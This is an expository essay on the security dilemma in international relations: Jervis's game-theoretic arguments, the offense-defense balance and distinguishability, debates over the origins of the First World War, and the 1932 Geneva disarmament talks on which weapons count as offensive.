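# The Security Dilemma and Whether Defensive Systems Can Be Told Apart from Offensive Ones

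## What the security dilemma is and what makes it worse

In international relations theory, the security dilemma is a situation in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make other states less safe. A government that fears attack buys tanks, fortifies a border or signs an alliance. Its neighbors cannot be sure what the tanks are for, so they buy tanks too, and the first government may end up poorer and in more danger than before. This can happen even if no state wants a war or another state's land. Scholars have used the idea to explain the outbreak of the First World War and, more recently, the wars in the former Yugoslavia.

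The political scientist John Herz named the security dilemma in a 1950 article. Herz argued that groups living side by side with no authority above them have to worry that others will attack or dominate them. To protect themselves they gather more power, which makes the others less secure and pushes them to prepare for the worst. No group ever feels entirely safe, so the cycle has no natural end. Herz thought the cause was the groups' situation rather than human nature, so peaceful people would fall into the same trap as aggressive ones. The historian Herbert Butterfield, writing in 1951, focused more on how people inside the trap think. A government knows that it means no harm but finds it very hard to remember that its rival can't be sure of this, so it takes the rival's precautions for malice. Butterfield thought this could cause a very great war between two powers that were both anxious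 to avoid one.

Most later writers start from the definition that the American political scientist Robert Jervis gave in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978): many of the means by which a state tries to make itself more secure reduce the security of others. The word "many" allows for some means that do not reduce anyone else's security, and much of the later dispute is about how many of these there are. The definition concerns the effects of a state's actions, whatever its aims. Ramsay MacDonald, explaining British naval policy to the Japanese between the wars, said that "Nobody wanted Japan to be insecure." Jervis accepts that this was true but replies that the problem was the effect of British policy, not British desires.

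### Why arms are not like bars on a window

Inside a country, a person can become safer without making anyone else less safe. Jervis's examples are moving to a better neighborhood, avoiding dark streets and putting bars on the windows. The bars may be ugly or fail to keep burglars out, but they don't threaten anyone else.

Britain needed a fleet large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, and any such fleet could also raid a foreign coast, cut off a rival's trade or isolate its colonies. When Germany began to build a powerful navy before the First World War, the British Foreign Secretary, Sir Edward Grey, told King Edward VII that a superior German fleet would allow the German army to conquer Britain, whereas no British naval victory could bring Britain any closer to Berlin. Jervis calls this half right. Germany did intend its navy for use against Britain, but the British tended to forget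 what the Germans remembered very well, that the Royal Navy could take German colonies and merchant ships hostage in any quarrel.

Iron bars protect a householder without threatening the neighbors, and the householder can also rely on police and courts. Without them, the householder might want a gun, and the neighbors might worry about it. States are permanently in that condition, which scholars of international relations call anarchy, meaning the absence of a common government rather than chaos. Nobody can enforce a promise between states, so a policy that would benefit a state if others cooperated can bring disaster if they do not. A government also cannot bind its successors, so a neighbor's good intentions today guarantee little about the next decade.

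Anarchy also pushes contented states to expand. No authority can guarantee supplies in wartime, so a country that depends on imports has a reason to seize their source. Jervis thinks this partly explains Japan's drive into China and Southeast Asia. States also expand to gain buffer territory. The British statesman Arthur Balfour complained that every few years the general staff gave him a new area to guard to protect the gateways of India, and that the gateways kept getting further away from India.

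### The fear of being exploited

Jervis sets out the logic with two games. In the first, which comes from Rousseau, a group of hunters can trap a stag and all eat well if everyone stays at their post. If one leaves to chase a rabbit, that hunter eats rabbit and the rest get nothing. The second, the Prisoner's Dilemma, differs only in that each player most wants to exploit the other's cooperation. Applied to armaments, the preferences are as follows.

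| Preference | Stag Hunt | Prisoner's Dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Best | Both disarm | Arm while the other disarms |
| Second | Arm while the other disarms | Both disarm |
| Third | Both arm | Both arm |
| Worst | Disarm while the other arms | Disarm while the other arms |

In the Stag Hunt, both sides prefer mutual disarmament to every other outcome, but they can still fail to reach it. Suppose mutual disarmament is worth 4 to each side, arming alone 3, mutual arming 2 and disarming alone 1, and let *p* be the chance that the other side disarms. Disarming then has an expected value of 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*), and arming has an expected value of 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so disarming is better only if *p* is above one half. Now suppose that a state which disarms alone would cease to exist, so that outcome is worth −7 instead of 1. Disarming is then better only if *p* is above nine tenths. Both sides still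 rank the outcomes in the same order, but a one-in-five chance that the other will arm is now enough to make each of them arm. If either side voices this doubt, the other has more reason to expect it to arm, which lowers *p* further.

Jervis argues that the security dilemma depends, more than anything else, on how much a state would lose if another exploited it. A state that could survive a mistake can wait to see what others do. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain took a relaxed view of upheavals on the Continent because it was an island with a stable government and could deal with an aggressor after its intentions became clear. Austria had strong powers on every side and could not wait that long, and its chancellor, Metternich, claimed a right to supervise the internal politics of smaller neighbors. Their different positions are enough to explain this difference in conduct, even if neither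 state was more ambitious than the other.

The Prisoner's Dilemma is harsher because no amount of trust makes disarming rational in a single round. With the values 4 for exploiting the other and 3 for mutual disarmament, arming scores one point more than disarming whatever *p* is. But if the players expect to meet indefinitely, each can make its future cooperation depend on the other's, and the game comes to resemble the Stag Hunt. Inspection helps for the same reason. So does breaking a large bargain into small steps, since each side can check on the other at every step and loses little if the other cheats.

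Preference orders of this kind appear in real military planning. Jervis reproduces a British army memorandum of 1903 about a possible railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. If Britain built a line and Russia did not, Britain would gain a considerable defensive advantage. If Russia built and Britain did not, Russia would gain a considerable offensive advantage. If both built, the two lines would cancel out, and Britain would have spent a good deal of money for no gain. The memorandum recommended building but, as Jervis points out, never mentioned the possibility that neither side would build.

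### Spirals and deterrence

Whether arming is a mistake depends on what the other state wants. A security-seeking state, which Jervis calls a "status-quo power", wants to keep what it has and would not expand if it were safe, while a greedy state would expand anyway. In his 1976 book *Perception and Misperception in International Politics*, Jervis distinguished two models of conflict based on this difference.

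In the spiral model, both sides seek only security. Each arms out of fear and takes the other's arms as proof of hostility, which creates tension that neither side's aims justify. Reassurance and restraint reduce this tension, and threats increase it. In the deterrence model, one side is greedy and reads restraint as weakness, so the conflict gets worse when the other side fails to arm or stand firm. The two models therefore imply opposite policies, and a government has to choose between them without being able to see its rival's motives.

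Governments tend to make the mistake of assuming that only an aggressor would fear their arms. During the 1949 Senate hearings on the North Atlantic Treaty, Senator Tom Connally suggested to Secretary of State Dean Acheson that only a nation planning aggression had cause to fear the alliance, just as only burglars need fear a law against burglary. Acheson agreed, and cited the proverb about the guilty who flee when no man pursues. This reasoning works for bars on a window, but not for arms between states. A government that believes its arms threaten no innocent party will conclude that anyone who objects to them is guilty, and so it will be unable to tell a frightened state seeking security from a greedy one.

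But the opposite error, treating a greedy state as if it sought only security, is no safer. Many in Britain had concluded that the First World War was a spiral that better diplomacy could have stopped, so they were ready to see Hitler as a man with limited and legitimate grievances. The policy they followed would have suited a security-seeking Germany, but in Jervis's words it "helped destroy Europe". The two models don't show which kind of rival a state faces, because a rival that arms in reply to the state's own arms fits both. The kind of forces the rival buys may be a better clue than the buildup itself.

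### The offense-defense balance

How much a gain in one state's security reduces another's depends partly on the offense-defense balance, which is how hard it is to attack and take territory compared with defending and holding it. In Jervis's account, the offense has the advantage when it is easier to destroy another state's army and seize its land than to protect one's own, and the defense has the advantage when the reverse is true.

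The balance between offense and defense depends mainly on geography and technology. Oceans, mountains and wide rivers favor the defender, who can concentrate forces on one side while the attacker crosses a few at a time. Balfour valued Afghanistan's lack of roads and railways because it kept Russia from bringing its greater numbers to bear across the country. States have also tried to create such obstacles. Russia adopted a broader railway gauge than its neighbors, which made it harder to supply an invasion in either direction. In the Washington naval agreements of 1922, Japan accepted a fleet three fifths the size of the American one, and the United States agreed not to fortify its Pacific islands. These terms were meant to leave each navy strong near home but too weak to win on the far side of the ocean.

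Jervis splits the offense-defense balance into two questions. The first is whether a state has to spend more or less than a dollar on defensive forces to offset each dollar its rival spends on forces it could attack with. The second is whether, with the forces both sides already have, it is better to strike first or to absorb the blow. Often both answers favor offense or both favor defense, but they can differ. A country might be able to offset a rival's bombers cheaply with anti-aircraft guns and still park its own aircraft in the open, where a surprise raid would destroy them.

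#### When a build-up stops

The question about money governs arms races, and a little arithmetic shows how. Suppose that one state, A, adds 100 units of military force, and that its rival, B, can restore its former security with half as much, because defense is cheap. B adds 50. Those 50 units threaten A somewhat, so A adds 25, B adds 12.5, and so on. Each step is half the one before, and the total is

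100 + 50 + 25 + 12.5 + … = 100 / (1 − 0.5) = 200.

The build-up levels off with A about 133 units above its starting point and B about 67 above. Jervis makes the same argument: if the defense has the advantage, each reaction is smaller than the move that prompted it, and the two sides reach a stable equilibrium. If each reply is instead 1.2 times the last, the steps run 100, 120, 144, 173. By the tenth move, a single increment is over 500 units and the running total is about 2,600. The build-up continues until bankruptcy, agreement or war ends it.

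The two sides need not react equally. If B adds 1.5 units for each unit A adds, while A adds only half a unit for each of B's, the build-up still stops, because 1.5 × 0.5 is less than one. But it stops at 1,000 units, five times the 200 it would reach if B also added only half a unit for each of A's.

The size of a state's reply to a threat depends on its nervousness as well as on technology. Jervis's equilibrium requires both states to have reasonable "subjective security requirements", meaning the amount of safety they insist on. Suppose half a unit of defense offsets one unit of threat. If both governments want to cover the threat 2.4 times over, each will reply to one unit of threat with 1.2 units of defense, and a race that would have died out will never end.

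#### Striking first

The danger in a crisis depends largely on how much a side gains by striking first. Van Evera (1998) illustrates this with force ratios in *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War*. Suppose a surprise attack could turn a 2-to-1 disadvantage into a 2-to-1 advantage. If attackers need 3-to-1 odds to conquer, the surprise gains them little. If they need only 1.5-to-1, it decides the war. Each side then has reason to strike first, both to gain the advantage and to keep the other from gaining it, and has little time to decide.

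Europe in 1914 is the standard example of how belief in an offensive advantage makes the security dilemma worse. Bismarck's wars had been short and decisive, and most statesmen expected the next war to be the same. They believed that whichever army moved first could break into the other's territory and disrupt its mobilization. Nobody believed this about war at sea, where submarines, mines and coastal guns plainly favored the defender. Jervis observes that the navies prepared to defend themselves while the armies rushed at each other. The beliefs about land war were wrong, because trenches and machine guns gave the defense an overwhelming advantage. Jervis thinks that if the governments had known this, they would have rushed for their own trenches instead.

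Beliefs about the offense-defense balance can matter more than the balance itself, and ignorance of it occasionally reduces the danger. In the 1950s the nuclear powers relied on bombers and missiles that a first strike could have destroyed. Jervis thinks the decade would have been more dangerous if leaders had grasped this, because they would have felt pressure to strike first. Van Evera holds that a perceived offensive advantage raises the same dangers as a real one, and that people imagine this advantage more often than it exists.

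### Can anyone measure it?

The theory relies heavily on the offense-defense balance, so it needs a way to measure that balance in a given year. The best-known measurable definition, proposed by Charles Glaser and Chaim Kaufmann in 1998, is the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory divided by the cost of the defender's forces. If a defender has spent $1 billion and an attacker would have to spend $3 billion to break through, the ratio is three. Higher ratios favor the defense. At a ratio of two, a defender can offset $1 billion of attacking forces with $500 million of its own, so an arms race dies out. Below one, each response has to be larger than the one before, so the race escalates.

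Such a ratio is specific to a pair of states because it depends partly on geography, such as whether they share a land border, as France and Germany do, or are separated by an ocean. Lynn-Jones (2001), in *Does Offense-Defense Theory Have a Future?*, reviews it alongside three rival definitions, one of which counts only technology and gives a single value for the whole world at any given time. To show that this last version can be measured in principle, Lynn-Jones imagines an annual exercise at the US Army's training center at Fort Irwin, California. A defending commander gets a fixed sum to spend on any weapons at market prices. The attacker gets more and more money until it wins, say, 70 percent of the time. Changes in the attacker's final budget from year to year would track the balance much as a consumer price index tracks inflation, with similarly arbitrary choices about what to include.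 The method would be of little use for measuring the balance in past centuries, and it could never show what leaders believed at the time.

Van Evera's definition is much wider. He equates the balance with the overall feasibility of conquest, and includes technology, military doctrine, the deployment of forces, geography, the popularity of governments and the state of alliances. He even counts General MacArthur's rush to the Yalu River in 1950, which threatened China and left American troops exposed, as a shift in the balance. According to Lynn-Jones, critics charge that this definition makes Van Evera's main prediction, that war is more likely when conquest is easy, a tautology. If "easy conquest" is defined to include aggressive doctrines, reckless deployments and other states' failure to help the victim, it already includes much of the behavior that the theory was supposed to explain.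 Some of these critics wrote to the journal that had published his article, in an exchange that appeared as Davis, Finel and colleagues, *Correspondence*.

Strictly speaking, the charge of tautology goes too far, because the prediction that war is more likely when conquest is easy could be false. James Fearon has argued that states might be more careful when conquest is easy, since losing a war would then mean losing everything. Van Evera concedes that this argument "seems deductively sound" but answers that very few policymakers in history have reasoned that way. They could not have this empirical disagreement if the prediction were true by definition. A sounder objection is that the balance between offense and defense includes so many factors that an analyst who knows how a war turned out can nearly always find that the balance fits the theory.

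The historical evidence is mixed. Van Evera's three case studies (Europe since 1789, ancient China and the United States since 1789) support the theory. Lynn-Jones lists other scholars, including Fearon, who tested versions of the theory against the frequency of wars or the outcomes of battles and found that it failed. In *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648*, a paper first presented in 1995, Fearon complained that the First World War had served as both the main source of the hypotheses and their main test. Formal models avoid this problem by treating the balance as a number the modeler can set. Trager (2024) does this in *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, which extends Fearon's later work. The large claim, that offensive advantages cause wars, therefore remains in some doubt. The smaller claim about build-ups is more secure because it requires only a judgment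 of whether a given force costs more or less to offset than it cost to buy.

### A separate question

The arithmetic holds only if each side's spending threatens the other. When B replied to A's 100 units with 50, A felt threatened by the 50 and replied in turn. If B had bought something that could only protect B, A would have had no reason to respond, and the race would have stopped at 150 units. If A's original 100 units had been purely protective, the race would never have begun.

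The size of each reply therefore depends on the cost of offsetting a unit of attacking force, which is the offense-defense balance, multiplied by the share of the rival's new forces that could be used to attack. That share depends on distinguishability, the degree to which forces that protect a state differ from forces that let it attack. Suppose offense is strong, so that offsetting one unit of threat costs 1.2 units. If every new weapon can be used to attack, each reply is 1.2 times the last and the race never ends. If only a quarter of the new forces can be used to attack, each reply is 0.3 times the last, and an initial build-up of 100 units leads to a total of about 143. If none can, the rival has no reason to reply, even though offense is strong.

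A state responds to the share of its rival's force that it believes could be used for attack, so a harmless force that looks dangerous will draw the same reply as a dangerous one. Even if one side visibly had no such forces, not everyone would be safe, because a greedy state could still buy offensive weapons and win with them where the offense is strong. The two variables can take any combination of values, and Jervis combines them to get four possible worlds, from "doubly dangerous" to "doubly stable".

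The railway to Seistan shows the difference between the offense-defense balance and distinguishability. The 1903 memorandum called the line defensive if it was British and offensive if it was Russian. The balance concerns whether railways in general help the invader or the defender. Van Evera concludes that in the First World War they helped the defender, who could rush troops to a threatened point on intact lines while the invader found the tracks torn up and the gauge wrong. Distinguishability concerns whether Britain could have built a railway that would carry soldiers to the frontier and be of no use beyond it, and whether anyone in St. Petersburg would have believed that.

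## What it means for defensive forces to be distinguishable

Jervis thinks distinguishability can do more to relieve the security dilemma than a defensive advantage can. A defensive advantage eases the dilemma without ending it, because each side's arms still threaten the other, though less. But if the forces that protect a state give it no ability to attack, it can become safer without making its neighbors less safe. Jervis writes that such a difference between defensive and offensive forces "comes close to abolishing" the dilemma.

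He says only "comes close" because greedy states can still attack and peaceful governments can still change their aims. A strong offense may also make defensive forces too expensive, so that even a security-seeking state buys offensive ones and alarms its neighbors. Distinguishability does remove the mechanism by which two states that both want to be left alone frighten each other into arming.

### What states gain from the difference

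Jervis lists three benefits of distinguishable forces, all on the assumption that the defense is at least as strong as the offense. The most basic is that security-seeking states can recognize one another. A state that can protect itself without buying weapons for attack has little reason to buy them, so its arsenal will look different from a greedy state's, and two such states can begin to cooperate. Offensive realists call this a vain hope. Blagden summarizes their view in *When Does Competition Become Conflict?*, writing that aggressors have every incentive to hide their intentions and then attack with the military technology they already have. This objection is strongest when those existing weapons are suited to an invasion. If an aggressor first has to buy visibly different ones, it can hide its aims only until it starts buying.

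That delay provides the next benefit, which is warning. Offensive weapons take time to develop and deploy, and a state can rarely disguise the process, so its neighbors can keep their own forces small until they see it begin. Governments do reason this way. In January 1939, when Mussolini told British Prime Minister Neville Chamberlain that Hitler was arming for defense, Chamberlain replied that no combination of powers could any longer attack Germany successfully and asked what the further arms were for.

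At the London naval conference of 1930, the United States wanted to hold Japan to 60 percent of American strength in heavy cruisers, while Japan wanted 70. Japan's spokesman argued that the extra ten points made an American attack possible, so insisting on them suggested that the Americans wanted to keep that option. American naval officers agreed that the difference would make an attack possible, but this did not prove that their government planned one. Inferring aggressive intent from a state's military demands goes wrong when that state is arming out of fear.

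If every state is content with what it has, governments can also agree to ban weapons useful for attack. President Franklin Roosevelt proposed this to the Geneva Disarmament Conference in 1933, arguing that without such weapons every frontier would become secure. Few treaties of this kind exist. Jervis cites the Washington naval agreements and the treaty limiting defenses against ballistic missiles, which rested on the peculiar logic of nuclear deterrence. He infers from their rarity that states are not always willing to make others secure, or that they find it hard to tell offensive weapons from defensive ones.

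### A test for defensive weapons

Jervis defines defending as stopping an enemy from entering one's territory. He counts a weapon as purely defensive if it can help to do this but cannot itself reach into the enemy's territory. Because this test depends only on what the weapon can do, it is useful to a rival who cannot see the owner's intentions.

Many diplomats between the wars thought that every weapon could be used for either attack or defense, and Jervis concedes that no simple definition settles every case. Often an observer can only ask whether a weapon is more useful in attack or in defense. But he notes that some weapons are almost exclusively defensive, though almost none are useful only for attacking. An aggressor may want defensive weapons too, but a state that relied mostly on them could not menace anyone.

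The clearest sign that a weapon is defensive is that it cannot move. Military experts at an interwar disarmament conference declared that armaments that could not move themselves, or could be moved only after a long delay, could only be used to defend a state's own territory. For example, a state with a strong line of forts, fixed guns and a small army to man them would threaten nobody. Jervis puts warning systems and nuclear land mines that could seal off an invasion route in the same class. Location also matters, because forts right on a frontier can shelter an army as it prepares to cross. The Germans called the French forts offensive for this reason in 1932.

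Short range is a less reliable sign that a weapon is defensive. A fighter aircraft that cannot reach deep into enemy territory is more useful to a defender than to an attacker, and Jervis thinks that Israel and the United States would have been more alarmed in the early 1970s if the Soviet Union had given Egypt long-range aircraft instead. But short-range weapons, unlike forts, can advance with the troops. Anti-aircraft missiles can hit only planes that come within their range, yet Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without missiles to cover the battlefield.

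Other forces can travel but fight well only on their own soil. Passive resistance is the extreme case, since large numbers of people can refuse to obey an invader but can hardly cross a border to use noncooperation against another country. Guerrillas are defensive to the extent that they depend on help from civilians who will give it only against a foreign army. If guerrilla war were easy to export and each guerrilla tied down ten defenders, it would be an especially dangerous offensive weapon. Citizen militias may lack both the training and the will for conquest. Jervis extends the idea to alliances of equals, which hold together better for defense than for conquest because partners in conquest expect to quarrel over the spoils.

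Jervis holds that weapons and strategies that need surprise are almost always offensive. A fort, by contrast, works at least as well when everyone knows it is there. Jervis compares weapons that need surprise to the concealed weapons that many countries forbid. In the mid-19th century, a Philadelphia newspaper argued that dirks and sword canes were useless for defense and that anyone who carried one had prepared for homicide.

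Weapons that break down fortifications also favor the attacker, and most delegations at the interwar conferences agreed that heavy tanks and mobile heavy guns belonged in this group. Defenders use tanks too, and French tanks, properly used, could have stopped the German breakthrough of 1940. To show that tanks still favored the attacker, Jervis asks whether each side would have needed them if the other had none. France would not have, but Germany would have, because it had no other way through the French lines. This comparison is more useful than asking whether a defender could use a weapon, since a defender nearly always could.

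### Weapons, forces, postures and policies

An observer might try to classify a single weapon, a state's whole force, its posture (the force together with its deployment, doctrine and readiness) or the policy behind it. Jervis moves among these levels, and the classification can differ from one level to another. Before the United States entered the First World War, Woodrow Wilson wanted to arm merchant ships only with guns at the stern, so that the ships could fire on a pursuer but not start a fight. The guns could have served either purpose, but their position made them defensive.

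A force can be defensive as a whole even if every weapon in it could be used to attack. A Japanese diplomat described his country's naval aim between the wars as "a strength insufficient for attack and adequate for defense". Any Japanese battleship could have shelled a foreign coast, but Japan could not expect to win far from home with a fleet kept to the limit agreed in Washington in 1922. Judging whether a force is defensive therefore means looking at numbers and distances as well as types of weapon.

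Biddle (1989), in *The State of Knowledge on the Determinants of Offensiveness and Defensiveness*, surveyed military writing from Sun Tzu to modern operations research and found three rough theories of what gives ground forces the ability to attack. In the first, it depends on the share of offensive weapon types in the force. In the second, it depends on numbers. A force is better able to attack if it outnumbers its opponent, and less able if troops are densely packed along the front. In the third, it depends on how commanders use their forces. Biddle judged that none of these yet amounted to a coherent theory. If numbers matter most, the same army can be harmless to a large neighbor and a serious threat to a small one, so an inspector couldn't classify it as offensive or defensive without knowing whom it might fight.

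The most effective defensive posture may be harder to tell from an offensive one than a weaker posture, such as a passive line of forts. According to the third theory in Biddle's survey, the strongest defense combines positions in depth with counterattack, while a thin, passive line gives an attacker its best opportunities. The Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz thought a wholly passive defense absurd and held that a successful counterattack could continue across the border. Troops who can throw an invader back need much of the mobility that an invader needs. After Russia's invasion of Ukraine, Biddle argued in *Is There a Difference Between 'Offensive' and 'Defensive' Weapons?* (2022) that determination and tactics matter more than the mix of weapons.

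Policy is the hardest level to judge from outside. According to Winston Churchill, the German Foreign Minister said in 1936 that once Germany had fortified its western border and the countries of Central Europe realized that France could not enter German territory, those countries would begin to feel very differently about their foreign policies. The forts could keep France out and could not be used to invade anyone, so they passed Jervis's test for a weapon, but they also freed Germany to put pressure on its eastern neighbors. Conversely, a government that has promised to rescue an ally may need an army that can invade, even if it has no wish to expand.

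### Four worlds

Jervis's table of the four worlds classifies postures rather than single weapons.

| | Offense has the advantage | Defense has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive postures look alike** | Doubly dangerous | Security dilemma, but states' security requirements may be compatible |
| **Offensive and defensive postures differ** | No security dilemma, but aggression is possible and gives warning | Doubly stable |

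In the doubly dangerous world, security-seeking states buy the same arms as greedy ones and have the same reason to strike first. Jervis finds no perfect example, but he thinks Europe before 1914 bore more than a passing resemblance to it. In the nuclear version, each side relies on vulnerable weapons aimed at the other's vulnerable weapons, and both understand the danger. Protecting the weapons would shift the advantage toward defense, which is one reason the nuclear powers replaced their exposed bombers and missiles.

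Jervis thinks that for most of history, defending has usually been easier than attacking, but offensive and defensive postures have looked alike. States rarely rely on fortifications alone, and the armies and mobile guns behind them can also support an attack. A state that seeks security therefore cannot infer a rival's aims from the kinds of weapons the rival buys. The amount the rival spends gives some evidence, though high spending may be a sign of fear, as in the spiral model. Because defense has the advantage, the state can respond slowly and can often stay safe with a smaller force than its rival's, which also shows the rival that the state cannot conquer anyone.

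In Jervis's nuclear example of this world, two states keep their missiles in protected silos, and each missile carries one warhead. Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles and needs two warheads to destroy one silo. An attacker that fired everything would destroy 500 missiles and have none left, while its victim would still have 500. Now suppose each missile carries ten warheads that can hit separate targets. The attacker could destroy all 1,000 silos with 200 missiles and keep 800. This change alone would return both states to the doubly dangerous world.

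Where offense has the advantage but offensive and defensive postures can be told apart, security-seeking states can buy defensive forces and wait to see whether their neighbors buy offensive ones, which would serve as a warning. Jervis gives no historical example of this world. He instead imagines two sides that keep their missiles on submarines but have become good at hunting each other's. This world is fragile because defense is expensive. If security-seeking states decide they can't afford it and buy offensive forces instead, their arsenals will again look like those of greedy states, even though the two kinds of weapon are as different as before. Cheaper defenses would turn this world into the doubly stable one.

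In the doubly stable world, security-seeking states have no reason to buy offensive forces, so a state that buys them reveals aggressive aims. If the defensive advantage is great enough, even greedy states can do little harm. Undetectable submarines would produce this world in the nuclear age, provided neither side believed it could fight a limited nuclear war. A breakthrough in detecting submarines would give the offense the advantage. If either side believed limited strikes were feasible, offensive and defensive postures would be harder to tell apart, because the forces needed to resist such strikes could also carry them out.

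Jervis claims that distinguishability nearly abolishes the security dilemma, but it doesn't follow that it protects states better than a defensive advantage does. States might be safer when their arms alarm each other but conquest is very hard than when honest neighbors can identify each other but greedy ones can overrun them all. The ordering of the columns can also be challenged. Trager, R. Daniel Bressler and Allan Dafoe model two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. In their model, welfare is highest when the defense is very strong, but it falls and then rises as the offensive advantage grows, so an intermediate advantage can be worse than a high one. A modest shift toward the defense from a strong offensive advantage could therefore leave both states worse off.

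### Europe before 1914

According to Jervis, European leaders before the First World War believed that the offense had a large advantage and that offensive and defensive postures differed little, so they behaved as states do in the doubly dangerous world. But he also argues that the doubly stable world would have existed in the first decade of the 20th century if those leaders had understood their technology. Germany could have made itself secure behind strong defenses, even with powerful enemies on both sides, and France could have made its frontier almost impregnable.

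This is hard to reconcile with another remark in the same article, that nobody could have told offensive from defensive strategies and weapons in Europe during most of the period between the Franco-Prussian War and 1914. Timing may explain part of the discrepancy, since the defender's means improved greatly over those forty years. The difference between weapons and postures may explain the rest. Rifles and machine guns could serve attackers or defenders, but an army dug in behind its own border would have looked very different from one with railway timetables for an invasion. No great power chose the dug-in posture, so its rivals never had the chance to compare the two.

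In *The Cult of the Offensive and the Origins of the First World War*, Van Evera (1984) gives the best-known explanation of why none did. He argues that faith in attack spread through Europe's armies and then its public, even though the American Civil War, the Boer War and the Russo-Japanese War had shown the strength of entrenched firepower. Joseph Joffre, the French chief of staff, declared that his army "no longer knows any other law than the offensive". Even in Belgium, some officers argued, "To ensure against our being ignored it was essential that we should attack."

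Ferdinand Foch, later the Allied supreme commander, thought he could prove with arithmetic that faster-firing guns favor the attack. If 2,000 men attack 1,000 and everyone fires once a minute, the attackers fire 1,000 more bullets a minute than the defenders. If everyone fires ten times a minute, the difference grows to 10,000. But the attackers fire twice as many bullets as the defenders in both cases. The calculation also ignores the defenders' main advantage, which is that a man in a trench is harder to hit than a man crossing open ground.

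Every European power adopted an offensive doctrine between 1892 and 1913. In August 1914 Germany attacked through Belgium, France attacked into Alsace-Lorraine, and Russia attacked both Germany and Austria-Hungary. A government that wanted only to survive would have had much the same war plan as one that wanted to dominate the continent, and each had to act first. Van Evera believes that the Germans attacked the Belgian city of Liège early to prevent preparations to defend it.

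The political scientist Scott Sagan rejected much of this account in *1914 Revisited* (1986). He argued that attacking was less foolish than Van Evera supposed. The German army went around the French fortifications and came close to taking Paris. The defense had an advantage, but its size depended on the ratio of forces at a given place, and no position was immune. Above all, the powers had allies to protect, which they could not do with armies that stayed in their own trenches. Russia had to be able to attack Austria-Hungary to save Serbia, Germany to attack Russia to save Austria-Hungary, and France to attack Germany to save Russia.

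Sagan accepts that defensive doctrines would have made escalation less likely in 1914 by removing much of the incentive to strike first. But he thinks they would also have weakened the threats that protected exposed allies, as happened in 1938 and 1939, when France's defensive strategy left it unable to help its allies in Eastern Europe. Van Evera later conceded that defensive doctrines can conflict with defensive alliances, because a state may need offensive forces to protect its allies.

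This is a serious problem for Jervis's doubly stable Europe, which works best if each state defends only itself. It is less serious if defense was strong enough that the allies could have held out alone. Serbia drove back the Austro-Hungarian invasions of 1914 but fell the following year, when Germany and Bulgaria joined the attack, so better trenches would have reduced the need for rescue but not removed it.

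Lieber challenged the older account more strongly in *The New History of World War I and What It Means* (2007), arguing that German leaders provoked the war to dominate Europe and knew that it would probably be long and bloody. On this view, they neither misjudged modern warfare nor attacked for fear that their enemies would move first. If Lieber is right, Germany was a greedy state, and visibly defensive forces elsewhere would not have prevented war by reassuring it, though they might have made its own preparations stand out more. Jack Snyder, whose work had helped to establish the older account, replied in *Defensive Realism and the "New" History of World War I* (2008), and the debate continues. In a forum on the war's origins published by the scholarly review site H-Diplo/ISSF, one contributor observed that historians still can't tell the leaders of 1914 what they should have done to avoid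 it.

### Why a security-seeking state may want offensive arms

The alliances of 1914 illustrate one of three conditions under which Jervis says even a state with no wish to expand will want offensive weapons. The simplest of the three is that defense costs more than offense. If a state has to spend $2 billion on defenses to offset each $1 billion of its rival's attacking forces, it may be unable to keep up, and a force that can strike the rival's army first may be the only protection it can afford.

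A state may also need offensive weapons to recover land that it loses at the start of a war. Strong defenses can help an invader hold captured ground, as Britain and France found when they tried to push the German army out of France after 1914. This need is easier to reconcile with a peaceful posture than the others, because the state can often wait to buy the weapons until war seems likely. It may also need only a few, unless the invader can fortify the captured ground quickly.

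The remaining condition is that the state must be ready to fight in enemy territory, either to keep a promise to an ally or because the enemy will not otherwise make peace. Many American naval officers after the Civil War believed that the United States could force an opponent to make peace only by destroying its commerce. The French government of 1799 wanted to keep what the Revolution had already won, including its satellites in Holland, Switzerland and Italy, but it attacked, hoping that quick victories would break up the coalition against it. Jervis remarks that France's aim of being left in peace made no difference to the surrounding states.

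In principle, a state could meet such a commitment without becoming a general threat. Between the wars, France might have had an army strong enough to attack Germany successfully while German forces were busy in Eastern Europe, but too weak to defeat Germany if the whole German army was defending it. Jervis thinks this balance is very hard to achieve because states usually calculate conservatively. France would have wanted extra forces in case Germany sent fewer divisions east than expected, and Germany would have had to plan for a French attack when none of its divisions were in the east.

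## The objection that every weapon can be used both ways

In 1932, delegates from about sixty countries met in Geneva for the League of Nations' World Disarmament Conference. Many hoped to start the reductions with the weapons an aggressor would need. Salvador de Madariaga, a Spanish statesman active in the talks, thought nobody could list them. He said that whether a weapon is offensive or defensive depends on "which end of it you are looking at." France's Foreign Minister, whose diplomats had to defend their country's armaments, agreed and concluded that a country's arms could be judged only by its intentions. His British counterpart, Sir John Simon, replied that even if the line is blurred, any practical person can recognize the ground on either side.

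Jervis quotes this exchange and takes a position close to Simon's, though he treats the time the delegates spent on definitions as some evidence for Madariaga's view. The details of the delegates' disputes make this evidence weaker than it looks.

### The attempt to ban aggressive weapons

In April 1932 the American delegate, Hugh Gibson, proposed abolishing tanks, heavy mobile guns and poison gas. His motion made the abolition of aggressive weapons the "first and essential requisite of disarmament," according to *Prohibited Arms* (1932), a report in the New Zealand newspaper the *Dominion*. A week later the delegates approved the principle of "qualitative disarmament," under which states would give up certain kinds of weapon, or place them under international control, instead of keeping fewer of everything. They asked commissions on land, naval and air forces to identify the weapons that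 were most specifically offensive, most effective against national defense or most threatening to civilians.

The Land Commission made some progress with artillery. Its report, in the League of Nations' *Conference Documents* (1932), starts from the fact that an invader has to break through fortifications. The experts calculated that breaking concrete about two meters thick took a gun with a caliber above 320 millimeters, firing shells of more than 500 kilograms, while a caliber of about 250 millimeters was enough for one meter. Every delegation agreed that mobile guns this powerful were the most threatening to national defense.

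The experts disagreed about guns below 250 millimeters. One group thought guns became threatening at about 100 millimeters, another at 155 and a third at 220. Guns in this range could destroy trenches and field works, which both invaders and defenders dig. The Dutch expert, General van Tuinen, pointed out that concrete needs four or five weeks to harden, so an invader could not build concrete shelters on captured ground in time to use them. Any such shelters would belong to an army defending its own soil, and a gun that could smash them would mainly help the aggressor. He therefore set the limit at 155 millimeters.

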